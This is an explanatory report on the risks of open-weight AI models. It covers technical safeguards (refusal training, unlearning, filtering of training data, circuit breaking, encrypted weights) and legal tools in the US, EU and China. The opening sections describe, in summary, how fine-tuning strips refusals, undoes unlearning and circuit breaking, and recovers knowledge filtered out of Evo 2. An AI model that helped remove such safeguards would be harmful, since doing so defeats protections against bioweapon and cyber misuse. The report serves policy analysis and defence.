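Refusal training is fragile because it changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of what the model knows in place. According to Stokel-Walker, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also sometimes weaken refusals by accident.

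Developers have also tried unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods, which had hidden the knowledge without removing it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so attackers gain the most from doing this to the models that concern governments most.

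### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, a developer can try to prevent it from learning that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by filtering the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The tests used biology questions that were related to possible threats but harmless in themselves.

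The filtering worked as follows.

1. A program checked each document for terms from a list related to biological threats. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90 per cent of the total, without further checks.
2. For the strong filter, the researchers removed all the remaining documents. These made up about 8 per cent of the main training data and 9 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality set for the last phase of training.
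3. For the weak filter, they treated the main data in the same way. In the last phase, a classifier read the documents that the word list had picked out and put harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed to about 5 per cent.
4. They trained the filtered models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model that they used for comparison.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. When the filtered models had to complete answers without seeing a list of options, they did about as well as guessing on the threat-related questions. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, the strong filter also removed some harmless biology, because a document about preventing infection can contain the same words as one about causing it.

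O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text, in as many as 10,000 steps (small updates of the weights). The models remained substantially resistant to relearning throughout, whereas other researchers had usually defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal calculations when a dangerous subject comes up.

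This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards but still a small obstacle. The fine-tuning text was about 1/1,800 the size of the original training data, and the computing for one attempt probably costs no more than a few hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more very cheaply.

They expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that teaches truly dangerous methods should be harder to assemble. A government laboratory could probably do it, but a novice would struggle, since it takes expertise to recognise which documents are correct and relevant. As with oblique queries, the protection is therefore strongest against people with little expertise.

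### When the missing information comes from outside

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a hosted model, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant summary. The owner of a downloaded model could do the same by connecting it to a search tool or giving it a folder of papers.

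Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped with this weakness, as the model then resisted answering even with the summary available. But none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

Filtering training data may still restore some visibility, because it makes the model's owner depend more on sources that other people control. If the owner has to search the web for what the model lacks, a search company sees those queries and can withhold dangerous results. With an unfiltered model, the owner might never need to search. The benefit disappears if the owner already has the missing information in papers or disguises the searches.

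Filtering works best for knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering helps with scientific facts but doesn't reliably prevent a model from producing abusive text, which requires no special knowledge. Filtering would probably be a poor defence against hacking too, because much of the understanding of software that a model needs to program well also helps it find and exploit flaws.

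Some researchers also worry that filtering training data could weaken a model's judgement. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this could leave a model "naive", unable to recognise when someone is using it maliciously. Losing that judgement may matter little when a malicious user has downloaded the model, since they can remove the refusals that depend on it. It matters more for the many ordinary users who never alter the model and might be stopped by a refusal.

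The results also may not apply to frontier models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only multiple-choice knowledge in models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. A larger model might resist retraining for longer, or it might infer the missing facts from related material that the filter left in.

### Knowledge that survives in biological models

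Models that train on DNA instead of ordinary text provide some support for that second possibility. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns to predict genetic sequences, excluded data on viruses that infect humans from its training. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe how a research team used a 7-billion-parameter version to test whether the exclusion had worked.

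The team fine-tuned the model on a small set of related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one GPU, the model could predict sequences of the excluded type about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. The team also tried a method called probing, which requires no fine-tuning of the model. They used the values inside its hidden layers to predict how mutations would affect a virus, and the predictions were about as good as those from another biological model that had not been filtered this way.

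The 50 steps in this study are hard to compare directly with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a language model could answer questions about biology, while this study tested whether a DNA model could predict patterns in sequences. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a model can't easily guess a laboratory method it has never read about, whereas related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model that learns about one also learns a good deal about the others.

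Evo 2's recovered abilities were still weak. Its predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and Wei and colleagues judge this far too low for reliable malicious use. The team had data only on influenza A for predictions of how severe a disease a virus causes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filters can fail than that Evo 2 is dangerous.

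Tse and colleagues describe two less developed ways of keeping control over a model's abilities. A developer could train certain abilities into separate modules and leave them out of the public release, though researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that a GPU would run or modify the model only after an authorised decryption step. This would let the developer do something close to switching off a downloaded copy, but nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model, and it would work only while the decrypted weights stayed inside the chip.

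## What the law allows governments to restrict

Technical safeguards give developers little control over weights the public already has, so a government that wants to restrict a model usually has to act before publication. It can use several kinds of law, but each binds only some developers.

| Legal tool | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How a government enforces it | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
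| US export controls | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or gives it to a foreign national | A rule covering the technology, or a letter to one company | Licences, fines and prison | Published weights, misuse by Americans and most models developed abroad |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Government agencies | The president's instructions | The president's authority over agencies | Companies that decline to take part |
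| AI Act (EU) | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Offering a model; stricter duties above a computing threshold | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | Copies that people already hold |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance (a proposal) | Developers that publish weights or fail to protect them | Publishing without insurance; a catastrophe | Lawsuits and criminal penalties | Developers with no staff or assets in the country |
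| Export catalogue (China, draft) | Anyone who exports listed technology from China | Training data, size, computing power or ranking | Registration and licences | Models already public, and developers elsewhere |

### American export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide which civilian technologies need an export licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. The State Department runs a separate system for military technology, as the law and policy journal Just Security explains.

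BIS first tried to control weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, thought it might have major effects on the global AI race. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros), with three exclusions:

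- weights that a developer had already published
- closed models less powerful than the best published model
- models that someone had made by modestly retraining published weights

BIS wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model from control, because nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was freely available. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

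The only American rule written specifically for exports of model weights never took full effect. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, as ChinaTalk notes, two days before most companies had to start complying. The rule would not have restricted open-weight models.

The exclusion for published weights reflects the general principle in American export law that BIS doesn't control most technology once its owner has made it publicly available without restricting further distribution. Kimi K3 probably qualifies, since its licence lets anyone pass the files on. A gated download whose terms forbid sharing might not qualify, so developers who restrict sharing as a precaution could face export rules that others avoid.

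In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending the company a letter requiring a licence, which was quicker than writing a rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia will get the technology. The second is an awkward basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

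BIS had never before claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. Export rules are written for things that cross a border, but with a hosted model, only the answers do, while the weights stay where they are. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the government still hasn't settled what counts as an export of AI.

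Members of Congress had already proposed bills to settle part of the question. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, one bill would have extended the 2018 act to remote access, and another, the ENFORCE Act, would have let BIS require licences for exporting AI systems that threaten national security. These bills suggest that their sponsors doubted whether the department already had such powers. No court has tested the June letter, because Anthropic complied and the department soon eased its restrictions.

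A similar letter could in principle stop an American developer from publishing weights. Unpublished weights are still subject to export rules, and posting them online makes them available to foreigners. But officials would have to learn of the release beforehand, and the developer could argue in court that officials were suppressing speech.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, an obvious chokepoint is the chips needed to train or run it, because a government can restrict their sale even when it can't restrict the files. Restricting chips does much less to control models that fit on a laptop, and it depends on foreign buyers having no good substitute for American chips.

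Licensing the weights themselves would be a poor way to prevent misuse. Just Security objects that licensing would end open access, because developers would have to check their customers' identities, and would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. An American planning an attack could download the model legally unless the government also restricted domestic access.

### Whether weights count as speech

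The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, a law that requires permission to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, even when officials cite national security.

The strongest support for treating weights as speech comes from lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s. The government then required a licence to export strong encryption and counted posting the software on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges reasoned that programmers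 use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to each other. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate way to appeal to a court.

The 1999 ruling in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the First Amendment protects source code is a weaker precedent than people often suggest, because the appeals court withdrew it later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking the rules down.

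The government also won one of these cases in district court. The engineer Philip Karn had permission to export a book that contained encryption source code, but not a disk holding the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government's purpose was to keep foreigners from using the software, not to suppress Karn's ideas.

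The argument that weights are functional is stronger than the government's argument that source code was. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how K3 works by reading its 2.8 trillion numbers. A computer produced those numbers through training, and people download them mainly to run the model.

Supporters of protection can reply that interpretability researchers study weights to learn how a model represents ideas, and that they can't share all of their evidence without sharing the weights. Developers also choose what a model should say and refuse, and a court might treat those choices as expression.

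Courts can treat software as both speech and a functional tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. When a law targets what software does rather than the ideas it expresses, the government has to show that the law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement limited to models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities would have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard. A requirement for every model above some size would be harder to defend, because it would also cover large models that passed every test.

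The type of danger could also matter. A judge could easily see a restriction on a model that breaks into networks as aimed at function, because the model acts on physical machines. When a model explains how to make a pathogen, the harm comes through the information in its answers, so restricting it on that basis looks more like control of content, which courts examine more strictly.

A 1979 case is a partial precedent for restricting dangerous information. A federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The magazine then ran the article. A restriction on weights would fail in the same way if another developer published an equivalent model during the lawsuit.

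Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it's unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because otherwise a government could spend years building a licensing system only for a court to strike it down.

The Supreme Court listed the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor has to go to court and prove its case, and the court has to rule promptly. Later decisions also require narrow, objective standards, so that officials can't deny permission to people they dislike.

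For model weights, these protections would require a published test, a deadline for running it and a judge who could overrule the result. The June letters provided none of these. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Deadlines create a safety risk, however, because the developer can publish when time runs out even if testers haven't finished. Reviewing evidence about weapons in open court could also spread the information that officials want to contain, so judges would probably have to see some of it in private.

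### What Washington requires now

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a vetting process without compulsory licensing. Mondaq describes the result as a mechanism for voluntary collaboration between government and industry. Developers can legally refuse to take part.

Trump's order protects companies less than it seems to, because it ruled out one way of forcing them to seek permission but left an older one, the 2018 export act, available. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used the act to require Anthropic to get a licence.

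On 4 August, following the industry letter in defence of open weights, the administration decided to apply its new testing rules only to the most advanced closed models. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that open models, including foreign ones, are completely exempt. Its account is brief and second-hand, and it is hard to tell from it how binding the rules are, since the June order favoured voluntary testing.

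If the report is right, the administration exempted open models, whose release nobody can undo. That makes more sense if officials expect tests of the best closed models to give a few months' warning about open ones. But the warning would be useful only if someone had the authority to act on it, and the August decision doesn't appear to give anyone that authority over open models.

Some American states have gone further in requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as the withdrawn export rule. It requires large developers whose models exceed that threshold to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission before publishing weights.

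### The EU's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open models don't have to meet the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The reasoning is that anyone can examine a model that meets these conditions. The European Commission interprets "freely" strictly in its guidelines, under which a licence that requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement generally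 doesn't qualify. K3's licence would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

A developer loses this relief if its model presents "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it for dangers, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

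The Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. That puts them above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six calculations per active parameter per token of training text. By that method, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have passed the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount for a model of its size.

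The EU AI Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. But a developer that reduces the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests would have trouble explaining why this is adequate when users can remove the refusals. The developer might have to leave dangerous knowledge out of training, or show that the model is harmless even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

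Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. An order to withdraw K3 would stop businesses from openly offering it to European customers, but people in the EU could still download it from a server elsewhere or get a copy from a friend. A developer with no European business could ignore the fine.

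### Liability and compulsory insurance

Governments could let developers publish any model weights but make them pay if a catastrophe results. Gopal and colleagues proposed this in 2023 alongside their experiment on Llama 2. They argued that under ordinary liability rules, the company that trained a model would owe nothing for a terrorist attack planned with an altered version. Liability would instead fall on whoever removed the safeguards, probably an anonymous person with little money.

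Their model is nuclear power, where plant owners pay for damage regardless of fault. The scheme would work as follows.

1. Lawmakers define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both, for example as a fraction of the harm from COVID-19.
2. A developer that publishes weights becomes liable for foreseeable catastrophes to which its model contributes, even indirectly, and whoever carries out the attack. The same applies if an employee leaks the weights or an outsider steals them.
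3. Developers must insure against this liability. Publishing without insurance carries severe criminal penalties.
4. Insurers set the price. They would want outside experts to test the model, and a developer that agreed to thorough tests would pay less because the insurer would face less uncertainty. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure.

The scheme would avoid a fixed capability threshold and make developers pay for the risks they create. They would pay the premium in advance, so the scheme would take effect before any disaster.

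One objection to compulsory insurance is that it would amount to a ban. By Greenblatt's figures, a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would kill about 30 million people. At his lowest value of $1 million per death, the damage would be $30 trillion, which is more than a quarter of the world's annual output and more than any insurer could pay. If no insurer would sell the policy and publishing without it were a crime, no one could legally publish the model.

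Gopal and colleagues allow for a cap on liability, as in American nuclear law, which limits the total payout for one accident to roughly $16 billion. The size of the cap would determine whether the scheme worked as a ban or as a modest fee. If a model added a 0.1 per cent chance of a COVID-scale pandemic each year, the expected damage would be $30 billion a year, which hardly any developer could afford as a premium. With a $16 billion cap, the insurer's expected payout would fall to $16 million a year. A company the size of Meta could easily afford that, and the public would bear nearly all of the remaining risk.

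Insurers would also have to guess the 0.1 per cent figure. They usually set prices from past claims, but there are none for AI-assisted pandemics, and estimates of the chance of one differ by a factor of ten or more. Depending on how cautious the insurer is, the premium could be high enough to prevent the release of a harmless model or low enough to allow the release of a dangerous one.

Courts would also find liability difficult to apply. Victims would have to show that the attackers used a particular model, although nobody else may have seen the queries. If the attackers used three models and a textbook, a judge would have to decide how much each developer owed. These problems weaken the threat of a lawsuit more than they weaken the insurance requirement, because a government can check that a developer is insured on the day of release.

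### How much of the supply is Chinese

American laws can do little to control open weights if the best ones come from China. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text sent through the model-routing service OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than a billion downloads and were the base for about 40 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face.

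OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they are often programmers looking for a low price, and large companies tend to buy directly from a provider. The figure for altered models is better evidence about weights, because nobody can upload an altered version of a model without having its weights. By that figure, about 60 per cent of the new versions still started from other models.

An American ban on publishing powerful weights would have changed little in 2026, because the strongest American models were already closed. It would have covered Beam, Reflection AI's American open-weight model, but Reflection's own trial found no significant difference between Beam and K3 in the help they gave people.

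The US government could try to keep Chinese weights out of the country, for example by ordering Hugging Face not to host them. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover "informational materials", an exception federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked orders against TikTok. Whether weights fall within the exception is unsettled. Congress could pass a new law, but the First Amendment gives Americans some right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it.

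Even a lawful ban would mostly affect companies that obey it. A person who wanted K3 for an attack could get it from a Chinese website, and most of the world's potential attackers are outside the United States, where the ban wouldn't apply.

### What China can stop

The Chinese government has more power over the supply of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 that officials didn't consider these models an unacceptable risk. He thinks the government gained influence and goodwill abroad from the releases, and that Chinese companies short of chips benefited because other people ran the models on their own hardware.

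Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent will lead to a crackdown, because the government already controls the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to cause one.

China restricts technology exports under its Foreign Trade Law and its rules on technology exports. Companies can export most technology freely, but they need a licence to export technologies on the restricted list and can't export those on the prohibited list. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to these lists, six as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the six, which include models trained on "core data" (China's most sensitive data category) and AI that can write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure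 or government systems.

The weights of a large model would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. The Straits Times described the parameter threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", but the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats such data as a separate reason for control, so a model can need a licence because of its size alone.

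| Test in the Chinese draft | Which models it would cover | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations | No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 | Train with less computing power, as Chinese companies already do |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four Chinese models, including K3 | Build a slightly smaller model |
| Global top ten | Uncertain, because the draft doesn't name a ranking | Difficult, since rankings differ and can cover usage or safety as well as ability |

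The first two tests measure size instead of danger, so neither would cover a small model trained for one harmful skill. The separate item on malicious code might cover it if the skill was hacking.

The draft also has large exceptions. Besides the exemption for public technology and the automatic licences for open releases, it would let foreigners keep using even restricted models through an app or API. The commerce ministry said this in published answers to journalists, reasoning that the underlying technology would stay with the company. The draft therefore controls transfers of the weights but not hosted access, which the American letter to Anthropic treated as an export. If Beijing ever refused licences for open release, foreign users would have to move from downloaded copies to Chinese servers, where the provider could see their queries.

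The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk noted. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that runs models more efficiently and might otherwise have needed a licence.

It is unclear how much control an automatic licence would give. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology exports, though those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to use the system mainly for monitoring at first, but thinks it would let them delay or block releases later. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke agrees that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is showing that it could.

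The registration requirement is already binding, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal interprets it as covering the licensing of weights to foreigners. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore took them no more than six days. As of 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the broader changes as proposals.

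Chinese companies seem to be reacting to the draft export rules before they are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and Moonshot those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it earns money when customers use its cloud service instead of their own machines. But the timing suggests that a draft Chinese rule can affect the world's supply of weights more than an American law could.

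A Chinese company might still be subject to these rules after moving abroad. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, Chinese officials reviewed the deal and the companies had to reverse it. Under the new registration system, a company must also report when a listed technology passes from Chinese to foreign control.

### What an international agreement would require

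The United States and China have given similar reasons for wanting control. According to the state-owned newspaper Global Times, Chinese officials say that AI for writing malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if terrorists or criminals obtained it. American officials gave a related reason for restricting Fable 5. Neither government would benefit if AI helped a small group start a pandemic, so an agreement limited to biological weapons and the most serious cyberattacks is conceivable.

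The two governments would first have to agree on which models to cover. The EU's threshold, the Chinese draft and the withdrawn American rule would each have covered a different set. A test of dangerous abilities would be fairer than a size limit, and it would keep working as smaller models improved. But officials would have to share methods for testing weapons-related skills, and each side might suspect the other of using the tests to learn about its models.

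Other countries would have to join too. Companies and public institutions in France, Switzerland and Japan already publish models, and the number of countries able to produce a dangerous model will grow as training costs fall. The agreement would also have to require good security, because a thief who published stolen weights would defeat it as thoroughly as a government that violated it.

Violations would be easier to detect than in nuclear arms control, because a developer can't secretly publish weights to the whole world the way a country can hide a warhead. Other governments would know within hours, but they couldn't reverse the release, so they would need notice beforehand.

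One way to provide that notice is to offer a model on the developer's own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with K3 for eleven days, and outside testers could use the model in that period. An agreement could make such a period compulsory, extend it to two or three months, and include a right to object if a test found serious danger. Foreign testers without the weights couldn't fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so they would have to rely on the developer or its government for the most important results.
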